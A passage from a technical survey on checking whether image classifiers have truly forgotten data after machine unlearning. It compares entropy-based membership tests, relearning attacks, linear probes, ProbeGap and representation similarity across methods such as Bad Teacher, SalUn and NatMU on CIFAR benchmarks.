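3. Keep the 500 most confident vectors for each class with their assigned labels, and relabel the 500 least confident ones as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the last layer on these 9,000 vectors, with every earlier layer frozen.
5. Measure accuracy on real test images.

The researchers used a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training. If that set contained real images, someone without real images might get slightly worse results than those reported.

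They applied the procedure to ten unlearning methods and to retrained models. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they removed each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy on test images of the forgotten class for the retrained models and eight of the methods. DELETE removes the forgotten class from the original model's predictions and trains the network to match what is left.

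| Model | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Negative gradient | 7.5% | 56.8% |
| Random labels | 12.8% | 71.6% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |

The original models classified 94.7% of these images correctly, so Bad Teacher's accuracy returned to about its original level. The update reduced its accuracy on the retained classes from 92.4% to 88.2%.

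The retrained models are an essential control because features learned from nine classes partly separate the tenth. Only recovery above their 32.7% suggests that an unlearned model differs from one never trained on the class. Average recovery for fine-tuning and SCRUB is similar to that of the retrained models, while Bad Teacher's is more than 60 points higher.

The contrast is sharpest for class 7, the horses. Accuracy on this class rose from 0.0% to 99.8% with Bad Teacher, from 0.1% to 11.0% with NegGrad+ and from 0.0% to 32.4% with the retrained model. Two-dimensional plots of the representations show the horses in one compact region after Bad Teacher and scattered among the other classes after NegGrad+. Such plots can distort distances, but they agree with the accuracies.

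The low figure for NegGrad+ is only limited evidence in its favour. Accuracy on the retained classes had already fallen to 88.6% before the update, compared with 95.2% for retraining, so the method had damaged the network. A linear probe also still classified 77.7% of the horses correctly.

The same procedure can miss a class that is easy to recover. For one Bad Teacher model with horses removed, ordinary random vectors brought accuracy back to 98.6%. When every negative number in the vectors was replaced with its absolute value, accuracy reached only 0.1%. A failed attempt at relearning may therefore mean only that someone chose the wrong vectors.

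The gap between Bad Teacher and retraining also varies with the model and dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was even larger for a vision transformer, at 97.2% for Bad Teacher against 12.4% for retraining. With a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet it was much smaller, at 44.2% against 39.4%.

### How far the result concerns entropy

The study doesn't report the entropy of the forgotten images, but for Bad Teacher it can be bounded using class probabilities in the appendix. On CIFAR-10, the largest class probability averaged 0.261 for test images of the forgotten class that the model assigned to another class, and 0.963 for retained-class images that it classified correctly. The bounds given earlier for single images also hold for averages, so the average entropy was at least 1.34 nats for the first group and at most 0.24 nats for the second.

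The Bad Teacher models had high entropy on the forgotten class, but the class was still easy to recover. This is a counterexample to the idea that high entropy means the model has forgotten the class.

The study doesn't establish that training for uncertainty makes a class easier to recover. The appendix gives these confidence figures only for Bad Teacher, so we can't compare entropy with recovery across the ten methods. DELETE was almost as easy to reverse as Bad Teacher, and its target isn't uniform. If the original model scores a horse image much higher for "deer" than for any other wrong class, DELETE's target for that image can be a confident "deer".

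The relearning procedure may also favour Bad Teacher models. It trains the last layer to output "horse" wherever its predictions were previously uncertain, and Bad Teacher has trained the network to make uncertain predictions about horses, so the uncertainty would serve as a label for the missing class. When the researchers selected the vectors by entropy instead of largest probability, recovery from Bad Teacher was again nearly complete for most classes.

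Someone might be able to recognise most horses from the model's outputs alone, without the update. With horses removed, the average largest probability was 0.244 for horses and 0.975 for correctly classified retained images. Suppose the rule is to answer "horse" whenever the largest probability is 0.5 or less. Since the largest of ten probabilities can't be below 0.1, an average of 0.244 means that at least 64% of the horses satisfy the rule. At most 5% of the correctly classified retained images can satisfy it. The rule would also relabel some of the retained images that the model already gets wrong.

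The results for forgetting several classes at once fit this explanation. When the researchers removed ten classes from CIFAR-100 together, the update raised Bad Teacher's accuracy on them only from 0.2% to 14.5%. A flat prediction may show that an image belongs to one of the ten classes, but not which one. The researchers give a related reason for the weak results: a low-confidence vector has no natural label when several classes are missing.

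A separate test suggests that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. The study also ran an earlier attack that uses five real images of the forgotten class to rebuild that class's weights in the last layer, and doesn't depend on low-confidence vectors. Mean accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 70.9% with Bad Teacher and 10.5% with retraining, so with Bad Teacher, five images were usually enough to locate the rest of the class.

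Neither attack can show whether the compact group of horses survived from the original training or whether Bad Teacher created it by giving every horse the same target. The results are therefore evidence about class recognition, not about traces of particular photographs. The researchers say that relearning a class doesn't prove the model memorised its training images.

### Finding out which class is missing

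The relearning procedure requires knowing which class was forgotten, and unusually high entropy can reveal it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* demonstrates this without any real images of the class. For each class, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximize the probability the model gives that class. The resulting prediction is usually confident for retained classes but tends to be much less certain for a removed class, which lets the attacker identify it.

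The attack works well when the attacker has the weights and one class has been removed. It is less reliable when the attacker can only query the model, and it stops working as more classes are removed.

The test also succeeds against models retrained without the class, so high entropy in this test does not show that unlearning failed. The test can still reveal that someone removed the class, which may be sensitive in itself. For example, a competitor could learn that a company has withdrawn a product line from its image search.

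The study didn't test Bad Teacher or methods with a uniform target. They seem likely to be vulnerable to the attack, but an optimised image can look like noise, and a network trained to be uncertain about real horses might still be confident about noise that scores highly for "horse". If the attack worked, someone with only the unlearned weights could use it to identify the missing class and then relearn it.

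### When high entropy is the goal

For some purposes, these problems are not a reason to avoid training for uncertainty. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (2025) considers a person who uses a model's confident prediction to harm someone. For example, an insurer might run a customer's scan through a medical classifier and get a confident diagnosis based on a corrupted record. The customer mainly wants the insurer not to get a confident answer, so the paper's methods make predictions uniform on a chosen set of corrupted images. The paper also proves a trade-off between this protection and the model's usefulness on other images.

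Here entropy is a good measure even though the method trains for it, because the uncertain prediction is itself the protection. The evaluator isn't using entropy to infer that something has left the weights. They should still test more than the exact training files, since the insurer might crop the scan or have a second one from the same week.

A company that keeps its weights private and offers only predictions can make a similar argument for class forgetting. Its users can't retrain the last layer, so suppressing the class may be all the application needs. But if the company returned full probabilities, users could apply a rule like the one for horses, and partly flattened predictions might still rank the correct class first. Returning "no answer" for every image below a confidence threshold would hide the ranking and make images of the forgotten class look like any other low-confidence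 images.

The argument is harder to make for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove a filter on the outputs, so the uncertainty has to come from the weights themselves, but users can retrain those too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, deleting the forgotten class's row from the last layer didn't help either. With a randomly initialised row in its place, the update recovered 98.8% of the horses from a Bad Teacher model.

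## When low entropy does not mean the data are remembered

A model can be confident about images it has never seen, so low entropy on the forget set does not prove that the model remembers it. The clearest example is a model retrained without the forget set. Those images had no influence on the model, so any confidence it has about them must have another source.

### Confident predictions from retrained models

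*Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* reports forget accuracy and an entropy-based membership test for its retrained models, averaged over five runs.

| Left out of training | Forget accuracy | Labelled as members |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 80.2% |
| Random 1% of CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 55.2% |
| Random 1% of Tiny ImageNet | 68.0% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 class "sea" | 0% | 26.8% |
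| CIFAR-100 class "rocket" | 0% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 class "Vehicle2" | 0% | 11.5% |

One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test wrongly labelled about 400 images as training data. Fine-tuning on the retain set gave a member share of 86.9%, and its forget accuracy of 98.7% suggests that the model had forgotten little. The member shares of a model that probably still remembers the images and one that never saw them therefore differ by less than seven percentage points.

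The retrained models do well because most photographs resemble others in the retain set. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use an existing measure of how much a model's answer depends on one particular image. For image i, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct | trained with i) − P(correct | trained without i),

where each probability is over repeated training runs. A clear photograph of a cat scores near 0, because a network gets it right either way. A mislabelled photograph can score near 1, because a network will usually predict the wrong label only if it has trained on that image with that label.

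Zhao and colleagues report that the vast majority of images have low scores. They built separate forget sets of 3,000 images from those with the lowest scores, the highest scores, and scores nearest 0.5. On the low-scoring CIFAR-10 images, the original model's accuracy was already close to the retrained model's, so they suggest that skipping unlearning might be acceptable there. Random labels and SalUn did badly on these images because they pushed accuracy below the retrained model's.

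The same reasoning applies to entropy, even though this score is based on labels and training on an image could change a network's confidence without changing its label. Suppose a clear cat photograph has entropy below 0.1 nats in 99% of networks trained with it and 95% of those trained without it. Seeing low entropy then multiplies the odds that a network trained on the photograph by only 1.04. If the figures for a cat in an odd costume are 90% and 15%, seeing low entropy multiplies the odds by six. Low entropy can therefore be good evidence that a network trained on an unusual image, but it can be almost worthless as evidence for a typical one.

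### Confidence in a look-alike class

After class forgetting, any confident prediction a retrained model makes about an image from the forgotten class is wrong. In CIFAR-100, the retrained models were confident enough about roughly 134 of the 500 training images of the sea that the test labeled them as members. The study doesn't report which classes the models predicted for these images. Retrained CIFAR-10 models tend to label automobiles as trucks, and a network with no "sea" class may similarly label the sea as "plain" or "cloud".

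The test's result depends on the available labels as well as the images. The researchers also trained networks on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, where the sea belongs to a group of outdoor scenes with clouds, plains, mountains and forests. Networks retrained without any sea pictures still placed 80.1% of them in the correct group, and the test classed 57.4% as members of the training set. That is more than twice the share of sea pictures classed as members when the networks used the narrower labels.

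Merging labels can lower entropy by itself. Suppose a network gives a sea picture a probability of 0.5 for "plain", 0.4 for "cloud" and 0.1 for "bridge", which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. If "plain" and "cloud" become one class, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. The two sets of networks were trained separately and had their own thresholds, so merging probably explains only some of the difference.

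Fitting the test to examples of unseen classes might eliminate the false alarms. Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this while adapting classifiers from one visual style to another, such as from photographs to paintings. They fitted the entropy test to separate retained classes from classes outside the dataset, such as curtains and calendars, and then applied it to the forgotten classes, which it should ideally also classify as unseen.

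It still identified the forgotten classes as familiar 53.1% of the time for retrained models, against 64.5% for models with no unlearning. In the photograph-to-painting task, the figure was higher for the retrained models, 64.1% against 62.5%, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. These models are a less clean example than the CIFAR ones because they all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may have included pictures of the forgotten classes.

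### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar images

Poor calibration is part of the cause. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that neural networks are often overconfident even on the task they trained for. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 94.9% on test images but classified only 91.1% correctly. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 75.1% and 68.0%.

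A network that is well calibrated on the retained classes can still be overconfident on a forgotten class. Calibration is averaged over a particular set of images, and test images from the retained classes include none from the forgotten one. A network retrained without that class gets every image of it wrong, so any confidence it has in those predictions is misplaced.

Hein and colleagues also prove that high confidence can occur very far from the training data. Their theorem covers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

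If we multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α, the scaled image αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow linearly with α. The softmax probability of the leading class therefore approaches 1, and the entropy approaches 0. For instance, if the leading class's score exceeds each of nine others by α, the entropy is 1.89 nats at α = 2 and 0.03 at α = 8. This holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have the same linear function in that final region.

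Some classifiers don't give low-entropy predictions for inputs far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples, so the scores become nearly equal and the prediction nearly uniform.

The theorem assumes that pixel values are unlimited, so it doesn't apply directly to real images, and a forgotten photograph is seldom far from the rest of the training data. The experiments are more relevant. Hein and colleagues showed images from other collections to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded the average probability it gave its top class. They repeated this with a network that had also been trained to be uncertain about noise, including noise adjusted to make the network as confident as possible.

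| Images shown | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

The ordinary network was more confident about noise than about CIFAR-100 photographs. Its average top probability on noise was 0.825, which implies an average entropy of at most 0.85 nats, far below the 2.30 of a uniform guess. The extra training removed the network's confidence on noise and most of its confidence on house numbers, but left its confidence on CIFAR-100 unchanged.

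CIFAR-100 is the closest of these to class forgetting, because its small photographs show objects from classes the network wasn't trained on. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images. High confidence on images like these seems more likely to come from their resemblance to the familiar classes than from their distance from the training data.

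Architecture changes that limit confidence far from the data can also change what low entropy means. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates those of the original classes as an input moves away from the data. If that class gets nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero because the network has classified the image as unfamiliar. An evaluator would therefore have to check which class the network was confident in.

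### How relabelling makes entropy rise and fall

Unlearning by random labels can make a network confident about forgotten images for another reason. In Amnesiac, as *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* uses it, each forget image gets one fixed wrong label. The network starts out confident in the old label, becomes uncertain between the two, and ends up confident in the new one, so entropy rises and then falls.

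The simplest example has only two labels with any probability. Modified entropy, which also takes the correct label into account, is shown for comparison.

| Old label | New label | Entropy (nats) | Modified entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 4.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 9.12 |

Every entropy value below the peak occurs twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. An evaluator who sees only an entropy of 0.056 can't tell whether relabelling has barely started or has finished.

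The study's results fit this pattern. The researchers first ran each method for 5 epochs, then for 20 with the other settings unchanged. The table gives the percentage of forget images that the entropy test labelled as members when the methods were used to forget whole CIFAR-100 classes. NatMU is the study's own method.

| Class | Retrained | Amnesiac, 5 → 20 epochs | SalUn, 5 → 20 epochs | NatMU, 5 → 20 epochs |
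|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 26.8 | 5.0 → 80.8 | 4.6 → 90.2 | 30.6 → 32.7 |
| Rocket | 14.6 | 8.7 → 79.2 | 7.0 → 81.2 | 11.5 → 12.7 |
| Vehicle2 | 11.5 | 9.1 → 77.4 | 9.5 → 82.3 | 13.0 → 14.4 |

Forget accuracy was 0% in all of these cases, so it did not reflect the change. For the sea class, Amnesiac's member share was far below the retrained model's after the short run and far above it after the long one. With settings carried over from the rocket class, the short run gave a share of 3.9%. Stopping somewhere between the two run lengths would probably match the retrained model's share almost exactly. For vehicle2, the share was 9.1% at 5 epochs, close to the retrained model's 11.5%, and then rose to 77.4%.

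The 5-epoch and 20-epoch results come from separate runs, each with a learning rate that shrank towards the end of its own schedule, so they don't show the curve within a single run. For some classes, the researchers also reset the last layer before relabelling, so the network wouldn't have started out confident. The difference between the short and long runs is still much too large to be noise, because the standard deviations for Amnesiac were at most 2.6 points.

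NatMU avoids the swing by changing what the network learns from the forget images. For each one, it finds the four wrong classes with the highest probability under the original model and takes a retained image from each. It blends the forget image with each retained image, using masks that fade from one to the other, and gives every blend the retained image's label. The network can predict these labels from the retained part of the picture, so training pushes it less to link the forgotten part with a false label.

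The researchers tested that explanation by removing the retained part and training on the masked forget images with the same labels. The network quickly learned the false labels for the partial images, and forget accuracy dropped sharply.

Random-sample forgetting shows how a match in entropy can be accidental. These are the results for a tenth of Tiny ImageNet.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Labelled as members |
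|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 66.0% | 46.8% |
| Amnesiac, 5 epochs | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Amnesiac, 20 epochs | 0.0% | 44.1% |

The short run matched the retrained model's accuracy because the researchers had tuned it to, but its predictions were far too uncertain. The long run came within three points on the entropy test, but by then the network no longer gave any of the images its original label. An evaluator who checked only accuracy or only entropy could have passed one of these models.

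### What a confident relabelled model may still hold

A retrained model was never trained on the forget set, so its confidence on those images shows that low entropy can occur without exposure to them. A relabelled model's confidence shows only that entropy doesn't depend on the original label, because that model was trained on the images twice, once with the right labels and once with wrong ones. Its weights might still contain much of what it learned about the images, or very little.

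The new confidence may itself be a form of memory. If the wrong labels are random, nothing in the sea pictures explains why one is labelled a bicycle and another a lamp. A network that confidently gives most of the pictures their assigned labels must have learned something specific to each picture. The researchers similarly argue that relabelling can make a network remember the forget images more firmly.

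Their results on the 20 broad classes support this. After 20 epochs of unlearning the sea pictures, the networks had the following accuracies on those pictures and on new pictures of the sea.

| Model | Forgotten sea pictures | New sea pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 80.1% | 83.6% |
| NatMU | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| SalUn | 13.8% | 26.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 14.0% | 54.2% |

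The forgotten and new pictures show the same kind of scene, and the retrained model treats them almost alike. Amnesiac got every forgotten picture wrong but almost a quarter of the new ones right. Bad Teacher, which trains for uncertainty instead of false labels, had a gap of 40 points. The networks must be responding to something about the particular photographs they were supposed to forget.

These traces don't show that the original labels can still be recovered, because they might have come entirely from the unlearning. That may not matter much to a person who asked a company to delete a photograph, because the photograph still influences the model and someone might be able to use the traces to identify it.

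### Checks that help to interpret low entropy

The first check is to compare each forgotten class with models retrained without that same class. The retrained models' member shares above range from 11.5% to 26.8% across three classes of one dataset, with standard deviations between runs of only 0.8 to 1.6 points. An unlearned model with a share of 27% for Vehicle2 would therefore look acceptable against the sea reference, but would clearly fail against the Vehicle2 reference. For random samples, the evaluator can group images by how much the model's predictions for them depend on their being in the training set. Memorisation scores take a lot of compute, but Zhao and colleagues found that a confidence-based score that needs less compute showed a similar pattern of which images are hard to unlearn.

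Modified entropy would distinguish the first row of the two-label example from the last. It doesn't help with a typical cat photograph that a retrained model confidently and correctly classifies as a cat, because modified entropy is low there too.

The evaluator still has to compare the model's wrong answers with the look-alike classes that retrained models choose. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* points out that earlier evaluations of class forgetting missed this pattern because they measured only the forgotten class's own probability. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) bases a membership test for whole classes on this pattern. The test uses retrained models to find the remaining class nearest to the forgotten one, then examines the probabilities that the model being tested gives to that class.

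The developer should also record entropy throughout unlearning, because the final value doesn't show how the model reached it. At each epoch, they can save the entropy of every forget image, along with the probabilities of its original label and any label the method assigned. If entropy rises and then falls as the assigned label takes over, the network is learning the false label, and any match with the retrained model along the way is a coincidence that depends on when unlearning stops. It also helps to continue for several epochs after the match to see whether it lasts. NatMU's member share for the sea changed by about two points between the short and long runs, while Amnesiac's changed by 76. Stability is not enough by itself, because Bad Teacher's member share for all three classes was 0% after both 5 and 20 epochs, well below the retrained models' shares.

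## Looking inside the network, and why output scores cannot replace it

An unlearned model could match the retrained models on entropy, accuracy and every membership test while its hidden layers still held everything the original model had learned about the forgotten images. *Forgetting by Rewriting* proves this by constructing such a model.

### A model with the right outputs that has forgotten nothing

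The construction starts from the original model and a retrained model. For an image x, let o(x) be the original model's representation in its last hidden layer and r(x) the retrained model's. The retrained model computes its class scores as W r(x) + b, where W and b are the weights and biases of its last layer.

Now run both networks side by side and join the two representations into one longer vector. Give the combined model a last layer with the weights W for the retrained half and zeros for the original half. Its scores are

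[W, 0] [r(x); o(x)] + b = W r(x) + b,

which are the retrained model's scores for every possible input. Its entropy therefore equals the retrained model's on every image. So do its forget accuracy and its result on any membership test, including U-LiRA, because all of these depend only on the scores. More images or cleverer queries can't reveal the difference.

A linear probe can find information that the output scores miss, because it replaces the last layer with new weights. The combined model contains both the original network and a retrained one, but its last layer uses only the retrained half. A probe can use the original half alone, so the best probe on the combined model does at least as well as the best probe on the original. The researchers built this model for MNIST after removing the digit 3. Its scores matched the retrained model's exactly, but a linear probe explained 85.7% of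 the variance in whether an image showed a 3, compared with 83.7% for the original model.

Golatkar and colleagues' hiding baseline, which deletes the forgotten class's output, is a more realistic example. Forget accuracy falls to zero, but no hidden layer changes and every probe gives exactly the result it gave before. The softmax divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − p_y, where p_y was the probability of the deleted class, so the entropy changes from H(p) to

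H′ = (H(p) − h(p_y)) / (1 − p_y), where h(q) is again the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q.

Suppose the original ten-class model gave a cat photograph 0.99 for "cat". If it spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes, deleting the "cat" output raises the entropy from 0.078 nats to 2.197. If "dog" had 0.009 and the other eight classes shared 0.001, the entropy rises only from 0.061 to 0.533. The entropy after deletion depends on the tiny probabilities that the original model gave to wrong classes, so it could be close to the retrained model's entropy or far from it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* describes this deletion as passing every output test, but its proof for deletion covers only accuracy. A guaranteed match in entropy requires the combined model.

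Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a related result without making the network wider. The last layer of a ResNet-18 turns 512 activations into ten scores, so a representation can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. If W is the last layer's weight matrix, a nonzero vector z in one of these directions satisfies Wz = 0. Suppose we add z to the retrained model's representation r(x) of every forget image x and leave the retained images alone. Every prediction on the training data stays the same, because W(r(x) + z) = W r(x). But any linear function of the representation that isn't constant in the direction z can detect the change.

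This second proof shows that a model can match a retrained model's outputs and still differ from it internally. It doesn't show that the original features remain, because z can be an arbitrary vector that contains no information about the images' content.

### What the proofs leave open

Neither proof is evidence that real unlearning methods hide information in this way. The combined model contains a complete copy of the original network, which no ordinary training run would produce, and an auditor with the weights would notice that half a layer is connected to nothing. Yong and colleagues call their theorem modest, and it doesn't describe a training procedure that would produce the shifted representations. The proofs show that matching outputs don't guarantee complete removal, but only experiments can show how often that inference fails in practice.

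Outputs can be enough when the hidden features can't change. Suppose a model computes d features that don't depend on the training data and learns only a linear last layer. Its scores on d images with linearly independent feature vectors determine all of that layer's weights, so two such models with the same features and the same outputs are identical.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* uses models of this kind to make deletion provable. The last layer comes from ridge regression, W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G and B are sums over the training images and λ is a constant. To delete an image, the developer subtracts its terms from both sums and recomputes W. The paper extends this to a pipeline that also sets λ and labels some of its own training images. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error.

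This approach reduces accuracy. With hand-designed features and 1,000 labelled images, the model classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then does not cover the images used in pretraining.

How much the hidden layers matter also depends on who can access them. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests remain useful when outsiders see only predictions, but say these tests aren't enough for open-weight models or compliance audits.

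### Linear probes and class centres

To test whether a network has forgotten a class, the evaluator trains a linear probe on the network's representations of all the training images, including labelled images of that class, and measures how many images of the class the probe classifies correctly. This requires access to a hidden layer but little computation.

A nearest-class-centre test uses the same representations but needs no training. The evaluator averages the representations of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. High accuracy means that the forgotten class still forms its own cluster, whereas a probe can succeed whenever a linear boundary separates the classes.

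Gao and colleagues ran both tests on a ResNet-18 after removing one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class.

| Model | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |

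Forget accuracy is the same for all four unlearning methods, but their representations differ widely. After SalUn, the class is as easy to recognise as it was in the original model, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ are much closer to the retrained model. The class-centre test separates the methods more sharply here than the probe does, with SalUn 47 points above the retrained model on the class-centre test and only 15 points above it on the probe. In the retrained network's features, a fitted boundary can separate the missing class fairly easily, but the class doesn't form a tight cluster.

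Gao and colleagues also tracked the probe and class-centre tests while using random labels to make the network forget airplanes. The network's own accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, but accuracy on the two tests hardly changed throughout the run. A developer who stopped as soon as the outputs looked right would have changed very little inside the network.

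The last layer explains much of this. In a network that shows neural collapse, the last-layer weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average representation. After unlearning, the retained classes' weights stayed mostly aligned with their averages, but the forgotten class's weights had rotated away from its average. Gao and colleagues prove that, for negative gradient with fixed representations, the best solution points the forgotten class's weights in exactly the opposite direction from its average.

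Their result is about accuracy, but it also implies that a network can give high-entropy outputs for the forgotten class when its hidden layers haven't changed. In this idealised network the class averages are all equally far apart, so by symmetry an image of the forgotten class gets the same score for every retained class. If its score for the forgotten class is lower than that, its entropy lies between log(K − 1) and log K, where K is the total number of classes. For ten classes, that is at least 2.197 nats out of a maximum of 2.303.

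### Why a probe should not find zero

The retrained model in the table had never seen the forgotten class, yet a probe recognised 77.4% of that class's images. Yong and colleagues found 45.1% for airplanes, also with a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A probe can recognise these images using features the model learned from the other classes, so zero probe accuracy is the wrong target for forgetting.

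Cai and colleagues compared 36 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, and found that the more accurate the original model was, the more often a probe recognised the forgotten classes in the model retrained without them. Recognition also increased during retraining, as the new model became more accurate on the classes it was learning.

A probe may therefore barely distinguish a network that trained on a class from one that didn't. Across 21 settings, Cai and colleagues report that probes averaged 80.1% accuracy on the forgotten classes for the original models and 78.4% for the retrained ones. In 12 of those settings the feature extractor was a frozen pretrained network, so retraining changed only the last layer and couldn't have changed the probe's result. That leaves an average gap of about four points in the other nine.

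The order can even reverse. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was 85.2% on the retrained model, 77.8% after SalUn and 75.0% on the original. An evaluator who took low probe accuracy as a sign of forgetting would have ranked the original model above the retrained one. One possible reason for the reversal is that the original network fits its training images more tightly than new ones, so a probe trained on those images works less well on new ones. The retrained network was trained on neither set, so it treats them alike.

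Lower probe accuracy is better if the goal is a network that can't recognise the class at all, as it is for Gao and colleagues. They propose tying each class's last-layer weights to its average representation during unlearning, so that a method can't succeed just by turning the weights away from that representation. They combined this with UNSIR, a method that trains the network on noise designed to cause errors on the forgotten class and then repairs it on retained images. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, well below the retrained model's.

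They write that their versions consistently reach lower probe accuracy than retraining, but their results include exceptions. With SalUn on CIFAR-10, tying the weights reduced probe accuracy only to 84.7%, and the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class rose from zero to 78.1%. Tying the weights made the network's outputs agree with its features, mostly by making the model recognize the class again.

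### Comparing each layer with several retrained models

For a deletion request, a probe result far below the retrained model's is as much a failure as one far above it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* turns this into a score called ProbeGap. The evaluator retrains several networks with different random seeds and runs the same probe on each. At layer ℓ,

ProbeGap_ℓ = |R_ℓ − R̄_ℓ|,

where R_ℓ is the unlearned model's probe result and R̄_ℓ is the average for the retrained models. The evaluator also reports the range, or band, that the retrained models cover, since a gap smaller than the differences between them means little.

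The researchers applied this to a ResNet-18 that had to forget the CIFAR-10 class "cat", with five retrained models. Their probe was a new last layer fitted by ridge regression. They used a simplified version of SalUn and an edit that removes the 128 directions in which the representations of cats differ most from those of other images. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Model | Own accuracy on cats | Probe accuracy on cats | ProbeGap (points) |
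|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% | 19.3 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 65.8% (64.6–67.2%) | – |
| Fine-tuning | 7.2% | 83.3% | 17.5 |
| SalUn (simplified) | 0.0% | 87.6% | 21.8 |
| Removing 128 directions | 3.3% | 0.0% | 65.8 |

SalUn has perfect forget accuracy but a larger gap than the original model. Removing directions produces the largest gap, because the probe can no longer detect the class. A retrained model would still have features from which the probe could identify two-thirds of the cats, so the complete absence of such features could reveal that someone had removed the class.

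A match at one layer doesn't extend to the others. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 14 methods to make a network forget the digit 3 from MNIST. Almost all reached a forget accuracy of 0.6% or less, but no approximate method stayed within the retrained models' band on every probe. After one edit, a linear fit at the edited layer explained only 1.4% of the variance in whether an image showed a 3, but a fit one layer later explained 46%.

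Information can reappear like this because a linear probe detects only linearly readable information. Suppose an activation is 1 for half the forgotten images, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all retained images. The forgotten and retained images both average 0, so a linear fit finds no difference between them. A ReLU unit then turns −1 into 0, which raises the forgotten images' average to 0.5, and a linear fit at the next layer finds the class again. A small ProbeGap is therefore evidence about only one kind of probe at one layer, and a more flexible probe might still find a difference.

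Retraining several networks is practical on small benchmarks. Yong and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 references for CIFAR-10 in just under one hour of computing on an A100 GPU and reused them for every method they tested.

### Similarity of representations

Two networks can allow equally accurate probes and still arrange their images differently. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangements directly. The evaluator shows both networks the same n images and subtracts each network's average representation. They then calculate the dot product between every pair of images, which gives an n × n table for each network. If X and Y hold the centred representations, one image per row, then

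CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries of two tables and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Rotating or rescaling a network's whole representation space doesn't change it. That is essential here, because two training runs rarely use the same activation for the same purpose. CKA needs retrained models but no class labels.

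Yong and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" from a ResNet-18 and measured each resulting model's average CKA with ten retrained models on the forget set. As a control, they tested another retrained model the same way. The table also includes their probe results. SSD is selective synaptic dampening, and POUR-P is a method that projects the forgotten class out of the last hidden layer.

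| Model | Forget accuracy | CKA on the forget set | Probe accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

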